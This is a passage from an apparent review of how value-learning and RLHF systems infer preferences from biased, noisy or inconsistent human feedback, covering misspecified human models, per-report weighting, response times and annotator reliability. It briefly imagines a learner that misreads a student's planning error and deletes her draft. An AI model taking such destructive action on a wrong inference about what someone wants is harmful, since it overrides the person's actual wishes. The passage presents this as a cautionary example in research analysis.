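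In the second experiment, the judges had none of this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program also ranked temptation lower. People therefore inferred a bias from the same route mainly when they already had a reason to expect one.

In the third, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the cafe once. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the cafe, and 27 of the 50 people (54%) thought so too. Chance could easily produce a split that close. The result is still decent evidence that people don't just count choices, since counting would have led nearly everyone to answer "doughnuts".

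Agreement with human judges shows that the program makes the assumptions people usually make, but not that those assumptions are correct. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for later work.

### A doughnut and a detour

A smaller example shows how much these assumptions matter. A woman buys a doughnut when she passes a doughnut shop, and the next day takes a detour to avoid the shop. The learner considers two explanations and estimates how likely each action is under each.

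| | She simply likes doughnuts | She is tempted against her wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a doughnut when passing | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Takes a detour to avoid the shop | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.045 | 0.42 |

If the learner starts by thinking the two explanations equally likely, the probability of temptation is:

0.42 / (0.42 + 0.045) = about 90%

If it starts with a 1% probability of temptation, the result is very different:

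(0.01 × 0.42) / (0.01 × 0.42 + 0.99 × 0.045) = about 9%

Both calculations use the same behaviour. The first learner would stop offering her doughnuts and the second would offer her more, only because they made different assumptions about bias before observing her.

More observations can make up for a low prior. If she takes the detour on two more days, the probability the second learner assigns to temptation rises from 9% to 93%. But the standard choice model, with its constant β, allows only random error. This amounts to giving temptation a prior of zero, so its probability stays at zero however many detours she takes.

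More observations also don't help if the true explanation is missing. Suppose she likes doughnuts and also likes the park along the other route, so that the two actions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. If the learner adds this explanation and gives all three the same prior, the probability of the park explanation is 54% and that of temptation drops to 42%. Seeing more detours can't help the learner choose between them, because both explanations make a detour equally likely. The learner would need other evidence, such as which way she walks when the shop is closed.

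Even if temptation is the right psychological explanation, the learner makes a normative assumption by treating it as "against her wishes". In the model, each option's undiscounted value represents what the woman really wants, which favours the plans she makes at a distance over what she wants at the shop door. Infante and colleagues' criticism of purifying Joe's preferences applies here too. Her route is equally consistent with her planning too strictly in the morning and recognising what she really wants when she smells the doughnuts.

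### When the learner assumes the wrong bias

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned in 2017 that a learner can go badly wrong if its model of people is misspecified, meaning none of the possibilities it considers is true. In one of their simulations, a woman has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After watching her put it off for six days, a learner that allowed only for random error was very confident that she didn't care about the task. A learner that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident of this.

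Checking predictions may not reveal the problem. In another of their examples, someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A learner that infers her goal correctly but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it could easily score lower. If the designers keep whichever learner predicts better, they will keep the one that is wrong about what she wants. It would go on giving her boring work even after a shortcut to her goal became available.

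Adding the wrong bias to the model makes its inferences worse. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. A learner that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

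### Learning the bias from behaviour

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person turns rewards into actions, then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as she did. Since behaviour alone is consistent with any reward function, they had to assume that she plans the same way in similar tasks, and either that the learner is given her rewards in some of the tasks or that she is close to rational.

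The simulated people moved around small maps with rewards and penalties in certain squares. Some were perfectly rational, and others were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident about risks, or too cautious about them. Half also made random errors. The table shows the average share of the maximum reward that a system would earn by acting on what each learner inferred.

| Learner's approach | Share of the maximum reward |
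|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assumes random errors only | 80% |
| Learns the bias, knowing the rewards in some tasks | 90% |
| Learns the bias, starting from near-rationality | 86% |
| Learns the bias with neither assumption | 3% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only when the learner started with some normative assumption. The learner with neither assumption failed almost completely to infer rewards, although it predicted behaviour best. On new maps it correctly predicted 72% of the moves made by rational people, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-rationality. The experiment produced the failure that Steinhardt and Evans had described.

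Shah and colleagues were nonetheless disappointed with their method, because the neural network was an imprecise planner. When they replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed rationality, the system earned 98% of the maximum reward from rational people, compared with about 87% for the network. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their detailed results suggest that it depends on the person:

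| Simulated person | Exact planner that assumes rationality | Network that learns the bias, with some known rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 98% | 87% |
| Too confident about risks | 98% | 82% |
| Short-sighted | 88% | 81% |
| Rational apart from random errors | 9% | 91% |
| Easily tempted, with random errors | 48% | 99% |

The exact planner did well even with some biased people, probably because the system needed to learn little more than the location of the best square. A biased person who eventually reaches that square still reveals where it is. Real preferences are seldom so easy to infer. The exact planner's weakness was random error, which real people certainly make. The network's accuracy also reflects the technology of 2019, so the need for a starting assumption is the more lasting result.

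### How errors can reveal more than perfect choices

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured how much it matters whether the learner models a bias correctly. It also used simulated people, because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function.

When the learner treated a systematically biased person as someone who makes only random errors, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see the large one further off. The learner assumes that she saw both and concludes that the large reward can't be worth much more to her.

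However, the model of the bias didn't have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias did much better than the random-error model, even if it was wrong about the bias's strength. It also did better than that model when it confused two forms of short-sightedness. This is encouraging for practical use, since psychologists often know which way a bias pushes people without knowing how strongly it affects a particular person.

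Chan and colleagues also found that biased people can be more informative than rational ones if the learner models them correctly. Given enough data, this was true of seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they simulated, at some strength. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned far enough ahead merged into traffic in the same way however much she cared about speed. A short-sighted driver swerved off the road to overtake if she cared a lot about speed, but merged normally if she cared less. There were four possible settings for what the driver wanted. The learner typically gave the true setting a probability of about 50% after watching short-sighted drivers, but was still at 25%, no better than a guess, after watching far-sighted ones.

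Random errors can help for a similar reason. A patient who never makes mistakes will choose surgery every time, whether it is slightly or far better for her, but a patient with a β of 1 will choose it 73% of the time if it is better by 1 and 88% if it is better by 2. Given her β, a learner can therefore infer the strength of her preference from how often she chooses against it.

This is a good argument against discarding every biased report, but the benefit comes only with a precise model of the bias. Chan and colleagues showed this benefit mostly in small artificial environments. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), a later paper from Berkeley, used demonstrations by real people to study the problem of wrong models.

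### What people compare when they compare two routes

A learner can also misread people who aren't making a mistake. In RLHF, people often compare two short clips of behaviour, and researchers usually assume that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, called its partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people also consider where each clip starts and ends.

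In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before a bad crash. The other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the first has the higher partial return. Most people would presumably prefer the second, because it shows better driving. A learner that relies on partial return would treat that preference as an error.

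Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the clip with less regret. Regret is again a technical term, here for the amount by which the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. When actions have predictable results, the formula is:

regret = best total possible from the start − (rewards in the clip + best total possible from the end)

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each move and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is five moves away. The best possible total is 45. In one clip the van makes two moves towards the destination, and in the other it makes two moves away.

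| | Rewards in the clip | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards | −2 | 47 | 0 |
| Two moves away | −2 | 43 | 4 |

The two clips have equal partial returns, so the usual model predicts that people will split evenly between them. With β at 1, the regret model predicts that 98% will prefer the first clip.

The two models also differ in what a learner could discover with unlimited data. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. The risk is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. People who always follow partial return will rank winning first, playing safe second and losing third, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the learner can't work out from their comparisons whether to take the risk. People who always follow regret judge the decision rather than its outcome, so they prefer the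 safe action when the prize is 9 and the risky one when it is 11. Knox and colleagues prove that a learner with unlimited comparisons of this kind can always identify the best behaviour. The proof assumes that people follow the regret model, so the learner still needs a normative assumption.

To test the models on real answers, the researchers taught people a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The improvement is modest, but learning algorithms that used the regret model also inferred good reward functions more often from small amounts of data. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise the best decision, which is harder outside a simple game.

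### Teaching people to fit the model

Designers can also change how people answer, so that their answers fit the model. Chan and colleagues had suggested training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that their behaviour would reveal more. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea for comparisons, aiming to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

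Using the delivery game, the researchers tried three ways to encourage people to base their preferences on either partial return or regret. The first displayed each clip's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it. This is impossible in practice, because the designers would already need to know the reward function. The second taught people to calculate one of the two quantities. The third changed only the question. Instead of the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", people were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage partial return, or which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage regret.

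They also repeated the third method in a game involving chance. There they tried to encourage people to follow another model, expected return, which counts the rewards in a clip and how promising its final position is, including the effects of luck.

| Method | Target model | Did answers move towards the target? | Learned reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | Partial return | Yes | Better |
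| Numbers on the screen | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training in the same game | Partial return | Yes | Worse |
| Training in the same game | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training in a different game | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| Training in a different game | Regret | No | Better |
| New question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Better |
| New question | Regret | Not reliably | Better |
| New question, game with chance | Expected return | Not reliably | Better |
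| New question, game with chance | Regret | Not reliably | Mixed |

The first method involved about 40 people in each group, but the others involved only nine or ten. The researchers counted each person's roughly 50 comparisons as independent evidence in their statistical tests, so the results may look firmer than they are. They judged the last column from graphs instead of testing it.

In a study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people trained to use partial return did use it, but the reward functions inferred from their answers were worse than those inferred from untrained people's answers. This contradicts the paper's conclusion, which says that all the training led to better reward functions. The researchers attribute the worse result to a weakness Knox and colleagues had found, that partial return can leave the best behaviour undetermined. Training people to agree with a preference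 model can therefore make the inferred reward functions worse if the model is a poor one.

The question about expected return moved answers towards regret, but didn't reliably move them towards expected return. Designers can evidently change people's answers with a few words, though not always in the direction they intend.

### Better reports or different ones

Whether this counts as improving reports depends on what people had in mind before the designers intervened. "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous, because people could reasonably judge either the result or the decision. If half the annotators judge one and half the other, the learner will wrongly attribute the difference to their values. A more specific question removes this confusion. Any wording influences the answer, so the original question didn't elicit uninfluenced answers either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence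 that annotators already adjust their answers when they think they are training a system.

In the delivery game, the researchers had taught everyone the true reward function, so they could check that the learned ones were better. People were applying someone else's scoring rules, so the training had no personal values to distort. When a system is learning what people themselves care about, nobody has the true reward function to compare with. Closer agreement with the model could then mean that the training has helped people express their values more clearly, or that it has led them to answer as the model predicts instead of expressing their values.

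In the surgery example, suppose the designers ask which treatment has the better immediate outcomes. Almost every patient who understands the figures will say radiation, because nobody dies during treatment. If they ask which treatment keeps more people alive after five years, almost everyone will say surgery. Both sets of answers would be consistent and easy to model. But the learner is meant to infer how much each patient cares about early survival compared with late survival, and the designers have already decided which one counts by choosing the question.

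Training that teaches people how to use the interface or what a question means is much more defensible than training that tells them which considerations should count. For example, designers can explain that a clip stops before the journey ends and let annotators decide how much the rest of the journey matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of answers for different models. One set can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and another that buying the ticket was a bad decision. A learner could likewise ask the patient about early and late survival separately, as long as it then asks her, in neutral words, which treatment she wants.

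## Giving doubtful reports less weight in training

Correcting a report requires knowing what form its bias takes. Often there is only reason to suspect bias, in which case a learner can keep the report but give it less weight by lowering β for that report alone.

### A separate beta for each report

Horter and colleagues proposed this as a remedy for the failure they had produced with a fixed β. A second language model, the detector, reads the question, both answers and the person's choice. It estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner sets β for that report to:

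β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises past θ. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a report with a D of 0.8 gets a β of about 0.05, and a report with a D of 0.2 gets about 0.95.

Now suppose four people compare a biased answer with a sound one, and three choose the biased answer. With β fixed at 1, the fitted scores put the biased answer ahead by 1.1, because logistic(1.1) is 75%. With separate values of β, training looks for the lead x that makes the four choices most probable together:

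logistic(0.047x)³ × logistic(−0.953x)

The maximum is at about −2.6, so the sound answer now scores higher. During training, each report pushes the scores towards its chosen answer by β × (1 − the model's current probability for that answer). When the two answers have equal scores, the three biased reports together push by 0.07 and the single sound report pushes by 0.48.

If the detector has the two answers reversed, the result is worse than no discounting at all:

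| | β of the biased reports | β of the sound report | Biased answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Detector right | 0.05 | 0.95 | −2.6 |
| Detector reversed | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.9 |

With a perfect detector and these settings, one sound report can outweigh 20 biased ones. If the detector makes mistakes independently from report to report, it has to be right about 78% of the time for the sound answer to win when biased reports outnumber sound ones three to one, and about 87% of the time when the ratio is five to one.

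### Why D depends on the chosen answer

Horter and colleagues illustrate their choice of D with a problem by Tversky and Kahneman. Linda is 31, outspoken and bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people pick the second answer, but it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

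Someone with statistical training may avoid the mistake that the question tends to produce. If D measured how misleading the question is, her answer would get the same low β as everyone else's, and the learner would lose its best evidence. Lowering every β equally also leaves the majority's answer with the highest score and widens its lead. A 75% majority implies a lead of 23 at a β of 0.047, compared with 1.1 at a β of 1, though in practice training would stop long before the scores were that far apart.

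An experiment on the smaller of the two test sets supports this reasoning. The trained model gave the correct answer 54.6% of the time when D followed the chosen answer and 9.4% of the time when D followed only the question, which was about the same as with a fixed β. A difference of a few points would mean little, because the test set had just 21 questions and the first version of D scored 49.2% in the main test, but the gap between the two versions is 45 points.

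Scoring questions by difficulty can still help, because a reward model applies what it learns from one question to others. It can gain from relying more on the easy questions, even though the weights don't change which answer wins on a hard one. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the choice model by how likely an annotator's feedback is to match her true preferences. The resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods. According to Horter and colleagues, methods of this kind rely on signs of difficulty, such as the time an annotator spends.

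### Tests with simulated bias

The smaller test set, BRU, comes from 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, and its makers worked with a psychologist and a medical data expert. The larger one, CogBias, comes from about 29,000 questions on 29 biases, of which Horter and colleagues kept 2,900 for testing. They turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and the answer the bias would produce, and simulated the annotators' choices.

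When three of every four labels were biased, the model trained on CogBias with separate values of β answered 67.6% of the test questions correctly. The score was 42.4% before this training and under 2% after training with a fixed β. On BRU, the scores were 49.2% with separate values of β, about 41% before training and 9–10% with a fixed β. The improvement over the untrained model on BRU could be due to chance.

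The researchers also varied the proportion of biased labels in CogBias:

| Biased labels for each sound one | Correct with β fixed at 1 | Correct with separate β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Random for each question | 49.3% | 83.7% |

The method also improved a second language model from 45.8% to 60.0%. It didn't noticeably change the first model's score on an unrelated test of truthfulness.

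The benefit depended heavily on the detector's accuracy. In CogBias, the detector picked out the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time. For the 21 biases where its accuracy was above 85%, training with separate values of β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point.

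Horter and colleagues note that even a nearly random detector didn't make the results worse, but the models trained with a fixed β were already wrong about 98% of the time and could hardly have done worse. In a separate check, the researchers added noise to D until the detector was right only 57% of the time, and the average helpful change in β was still larger than the average harmful one. However, they only recalculated β and didn't train new models, and the comparison doesn't account for how many labels are biased. A model trained with those weights could easily still have learned the majority's mistake.

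### Where the right answers came from

In the first row of the table, there is one biased label for each sound one, so the labels give no information about which answer is correct. The trained model still got 82.7% right, close to the detector's own accuracy of 82.2%, so it must have learned which answers are correct mostly from the detector. In the rows with three or five biased labels for each sound one, the labels favoured the wrong answer overall.

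The method may still be useful, but the experiments tested only whether a detector can override bad labels. They didn't test whether the method preserves what people really value, because the simulated annotators had no values to preserve. Horter and colleagues also didn't compare the method with training on the detector's verdicts alone, which might have worked just as well.

The detector also relied on an outside standard, since every question had a correct answer. For CogBias, the researchers gave the detector 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its scores where it tended to get the direction wrong. They also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ. This is reasonable for the Linda problem, where probability theory determines the right answer, but nothing comparable determines the right choice between surgery and radiation.

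The Milan replication shows how much this matters. Most students chose surgery after seeing the survival figures and radiation after seeing the mortality figures. Suppose the detector assigns a D of 0.8 to the answers it flags as biased and 0.2 to the rest, with k and θ as before.

| Answers the detector considers biased | Surgery's fitted lead |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Radiation after the mortality wording | 1.64 |
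| Surgery after the survival wording | −1.55 |
| Both | 0.07 |

The last row discounts every answer that chose the option its wording favored, which may seem the fairest policy. This leaves mainly the students who chose against their leaflet, and they divide almost evenly between the treatments. But when Macchi and Zulato gave new students figures that added up, more than 70% chose surgery under either wording. No weighting in the table reproduces that result, though discounting radiation choices made after the mortality wording does shift the balance toward surgery.

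Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide what people really prefer risks paternalism. They say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. Framing meets that condition, but the condition doesn't determine which of the two answers to reinterpret.

### A low beta describes noise

In the choice model with a β of 0.047, a person picks an option that is better by 1 only 51% of the time, which is close to chance. This fits some annotators well. Ghafouri and colleagues found one who rated the same exchange, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They classified 25 of 44 such conflicts between repeated ratings as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no real preference to report.

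A low β represents mistakes as random, which doesn't fit someone who falls for the Linda problem, because she would probably choose the same wrong answer every time. Lowering β weakens her report but doesn't reverse it, since any positive β still shifts the scores towards the option she chose. The learner also loses information about her values that an explicit model of the bias might recover from her mistake.

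A negative β would make each choice count as evidence for the option the person rejected. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) allows negative values so that it can represent annotators who tend to prefer worse answers, either because they lack expertise or on purpose. It would be reckless to treat ordinary bias this way, because someone can choose an option for a bad reason and still prefer it. For example, Norma picked the box of pears because she thought it held bananas, but she might still prefer the pears.

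### Response time

Designers can also look for signs of reliability that don't require an opinion about the answers. The time someone takes to choose is among the cheapest to collect. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence builds up randomly but on average drifts towards the better option, and faster when the difference in value is larger. The person answers when the evidence reaches a boundary. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) places the boundaries at ½ and −½, which gives the same choice probabilities as the standard model with a β of 1. The average time, in the model's own units, is:

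time = logistic-style share ÷ difference, or tanh(difference / 2) / (2 × difference)

| Difference in value | Chooses the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.10 |

Between the last two rows, the choices barely change but the response time falls by about a third. Response times are therefore most informative about strong preferences, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also finds. If everyone chooses surgery, their response times might show how much better they think it is, which their choices alone can't.

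Response times depend partly on how fast an annotator reads and how long the answers are. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to correct for this by comparing times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's own answers. It uses only the order of the times, and within a group, a quicker comparison should end up with a larger difference in scores than a slower one. In simulations, this matched the standard method with 61–83% of the data.

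Response time was not a useful signal when Kaufmann and colleagues tried it on real answers. They used MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 annotators compared answers by language models, and tested the resulting reward models on a separate benchmark. Using annotators' own ratings of whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Using the agreement among the four annotators who judged each comparison raised it by 3.0. The researchers suspect that the times were uninformative because annotators also had to fill in reasons and other ratings.

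Even clean response times wouldn't identify bias. A person who finds the wrong answer about Linda obvious will choose it quickly, and a learner that trusts quick answers more would give that mistake more weight. Speed helps measure how strong a preference is once there is some other reason to believe the report.

### Agreement and learned reliability

Agreement did best in that comparison, and several recent methods use it to estimate how far to trust each annotator. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every comparison has a true answer that nobody observes directly. Their method alternates between two steps:

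1. Estimate the true answer to each comparison, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable.
2. Estimate each annotator's reliability from how often she gives those answers.

Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the chance that B is correct is (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1), or 80%, so the one reliable annotator outweighs the other two. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and training the model with those probabilities as the labels' weights.

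Huang and colleagues' method improved 32 of 36 benchmark scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. The benchmarks measure how often a model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model, so they don't show whether the method came closer to the annotators' values.

Assuming a true answer is dangerous when most annotators share a bias, because the method would treat their answer as true and rate anyone who disagreed as unreliable. In the example with three biased reports and one sound one, it would discount the sound report, just as a reversed detector would. Measuring agreement is a good way to find careless annotators, but it can't reveal an error that nearly everyone makes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that mistakes can be correlated across annotators.

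Other methods learn a β for each annotator together with the scores. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that its version withstands both spammers, who answer without trying, and workers who answer wrongly on purpose. But these estimates can be weak when there are only two options, as in most RLHF comparisons. *REALM* (2026), which estimates expertise from labels without an answer key, ranked annotators correctly in all 15 of its tests. On tasks with more than two options, it estimated the best annotator's expertise at between 0.81 and 0.99, when the true value was 0.9, but on a task with two options it estimated 0.28.

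Liu and colleagues let β depend on facts about the annotator and her situation. They show that the learner then needs part of the formula for β in advance. Otherwise, it can't distinguish a population of competent people who like helpful answers from one of people who dislike them but consistently choose against their own preferences. This is the same sign-reversed account as in the patient example, and fixing part of the formula beforehand is the normative assumption that rules it out.

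Facts about annotators may be poor predictors of their reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little or none of the difference in how consistent people were. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, adds that one fixed reliability score per annotator can't represent someone who is reliable only in some contexts. For example, a nurse may be good at judging medical answers but not legal ones.

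### Expertise

Designers could avoid some of these problems by giving acknowledged experts more weight from the start. Whether they should depends on the annotators' role. In one role Coyne describes, annotators provide evidence about something that doesn't depend on their own wishes, such as whether an answer breaks a rule against giving financial advice. In that role, annotators with more expertise deserve more weight.

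A small set of expert answers can help find doubtful reports. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how much each piece of feedback affects a reward model, and uses expert feedback as the standard for analysing non-experts' labels. Designers could then examine the reports that move the model furthest from the experts' judgments, instead of rechecking every report.

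An oncologist's answer should count for more than a patient's on how many people survive five years after surgery, but the oncologist is no expert on how much an early death matters to that patient. A learner therefore needs to separate the two questions before it weights answers by medical training, and should use that weighting only for the first.

### Weighting, dropping and asking again

Weighting doubtful reports can be nearly the same as dropping them if k is large. With a k of 10, the weight β falls from 0.95 to 0.05 as the bias score D rises by 0.6. Horter and colleagues used a k of 30 for CogBias, which shortens that rise to 0.2, and 100 for BRU, which shortens it to 0.06. At 100, most reports get either almost full weight or almost none. For BRU they also set θ at the median of the bias scores, so about half the possible answers counted as suspect however biased they were.

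Weighting is clearly better when the detector's result is uncertain, because a report with a D near θ keeps about half its influence, whereas a filter would keep or discard it entirely. Dropping reports is safer when every report on a question is suspect, because the majority view among them will prevail even at a very low β if no other evidence opposes it. If the learner drops them all, the reward model relies on what it learned from other questions, and designers can see that they have no good evidence on this one.

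Huang and colleagues provide some evidence on how the two work together. Their method also drops comparisons that it judges to be ties, and the share of ties in MultiPref rose from 12% under simple voting to 29%. It then gives the remaining comparisons more weight when reliable annotators agree, though never less than half the full weight. On one of the benchmarks, a model trained on MultiPref scored as follows:

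| Treatment of the reports | Score |
|---|---|
| Simple voting, equal weights | 43.7% |
| Simple voting, without the comparisons annotators felt least sure of | 45.2% |
| Reweighting only | 42.5% |
| Re-estimated answers and dropped ties, equal weights | 45.4% |
| Re-estimated answers, dropped ties and reweighting | 46.6% |

Reweighting alone did slightly worse than doing nothing, and most of the gain came from re-estimating answers and dropping ties. These results come from one model on one benchmark, so the order of the middle rows could easily change, but they give little support to the idea that weights can make up for wrong labels. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They used small language models to simulate unreliable human supervision, and found that improving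 the labels was more valuable than optimising on the comparisons.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that how to treat a doubtful report depends on why it is doubtful. They would exclude or down-weight non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real preference on the question. If people built a preference on the spot, they would improve the question and interpret the answers cautiously. If the question or the interface caused the problem, they would fix the cause or screen the annotators. They leave open whether filtering or weighting reports by their tests produces better reward models.

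Asking again is the only one of these options that can add information about the person. A lower β for a Milan student who counted 108 deaths reduces the damage from her mistake, but a clearer leaflet could reveal which treatment she wants. Repeating simple comparisons needn't take long. At 5,000 labels in five hours, repeating one label in ten would add half an hour, though checking what people understood would take longer. Weighting is more useful for old datasets, whose annotators nobody can reach, and for reports too numerous or too minor to be worth a second question.

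## Checking whether sound reports were discounted

A bias detector can be right most of the time and still be wrong about most of the reports it flags. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reports are biased, and that a detector judges 82% of the biased reports and 82% of the sound ones correctly. (That is close to the score of the detector that Horter and colleagues used, though on a slightly different task.)

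| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| Sound | 162 | 738 | 900 |
| Total | 244 | 756 | 1,000 |

Two-thirds of the flagged reports are sound, because the detector checks nine times as many sound reports as biased ones and misjudges some of them. If 750 of the 1,000 reports were biased, the same detector would flag 615 biased reports and only 45 sound ones, so 93% of its flags would be right. Designers who test a detector on mostly biased reports and then use it on reports from ordinary annotators can expect far more false alarms than they saw in testing.

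The number of flags can also be misleading, because this detector would flag 180 in 1,000 reports even if none were biased. Designers can correct for this if they know the detector's error rates, but they can measure those rates only on questions with correct answers.

The harm from false alarms depends on which reports the detector wrongly flags. Suppose 540 of the 900 sound reports favour surgery and 360 favour radiation. If the detector wrongly flags 18% of each group and the designers drop them, surgery still has 60% of the remaining sound reports. If all 162 false alarms are reports favouring radiation, surgery's share rises to 73%, and nothing in the remaining data shows the error.

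### What happened when health economists deleted answers

Health economists have argued for two decades about deleting suspect answers. They often use discrete choice experiments, questionnaires in which people choose between hypothetical treatments or services that differ in features such as cost, waiting time and risk. Many include a dominance test, a question in which one option is supposed to be plainly better, and some researchers delete the answers of people who pick the other one. Some delete the answers of people who seem to decide by a single feature, such as always taking the lowest risk.

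Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, recommended caution about deleting such responses. They argued that some answers researchers call irrational may not be, and that deletion can remove valid preferences, leave a sample that no longer represents the population, and weaken the statistical analysis.

Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the ‘irrational’*, asked people to think aloud as they answered such a questionnaire. Some people whom the tests classed as irrational gave sensible reasons for their answers. Some had assumed that a more expensive medical test would be better, so they were paying for quality that the questionnaire didn't mention. People who seemed to decide by one feature cared about it a great deal and weren't trying to save effort.

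This weakens the case for dominance as a rule that a single report can break. Someone who overpays for electricity makes a mistake because the electricity is identical, but a patient can't be sure that two medical tests are identical. Spoken reasons aren't proof, because they can be rationalisations, but reasons people give while choosing are probably better evidence than reasons they give afterwards.

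*Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 experiments published in 2015. Of these, 28 used a dominance test, and 46% of those 28 excluded people because of it. Most researchers who gave a reason for the test were worried about understanding or attention, and only three studies mentioned rationality.

Tervonen and colleagues point out that the standard choice model predicts some failures because it allows for random error. They compared the predicted and actual failures for 14 of these tests. Fewer people failed than the model predicted in seven tests, about as many in five, and more in two. So random error alone could explain the failures in 12 of the 14. In the only study where more than 10% of people failed, neither option was dominant, so the question was flawed.

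A value learner could copy this check with little effort, but it has a weakness. A badly designed study produces scores that are close together, so the model predicts many failures (49% for one study), and almost any number of failures then looks normal.

Ten of the 28 studies tested whether excluding people changed their results, and none found that it did. That is reassuring about averages, but the excluded groups were mostly small, and Tervonen and colleagues warn that the people excluded may have lower health literacy or be less comfortable with numbers. A health service could exclude their answers, see no change in its model, and still know less about the patients who most need clear information.

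A different test did change the results. Rezaei and Patterson (2015), in *Detecting, Non-Transitive, Inconsistent Responses in Discrete Choice Experiments*, looked for conflicts between one person's answers. For example, a traveller might accept a train that is one step faster than the alternative and two steps more expensive, but later reject one that is two steps faster and only one step more expensive, which is a better deal in both respects. They found such conflicts in all three experiments they examined, and found more in the more complex ones. The conflicting answers significantly affected how much weight people seemed to give each feature, and excluding them made the model fit better.

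The better fit is weak evidence that the excluded answers were wrong, because a model that assumes consistent preferences will almost always fit better once the inconsistent answers are removed. Rezaei and Patterson say they aimed to measure the effect of removing such answers, not to recommend it.

### The values of the person who checks

If designers read the flagged reports to decide which ones are really mistaken, their own values may affect their decisions, because people's values affect what they take someone else to really want. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked observers how far a person's behaviour reflected his true self, the person he is deep down. Observers saw more of the true self in behaviour they considered morally good, and their own moral values influenced which behaviour they considered good.

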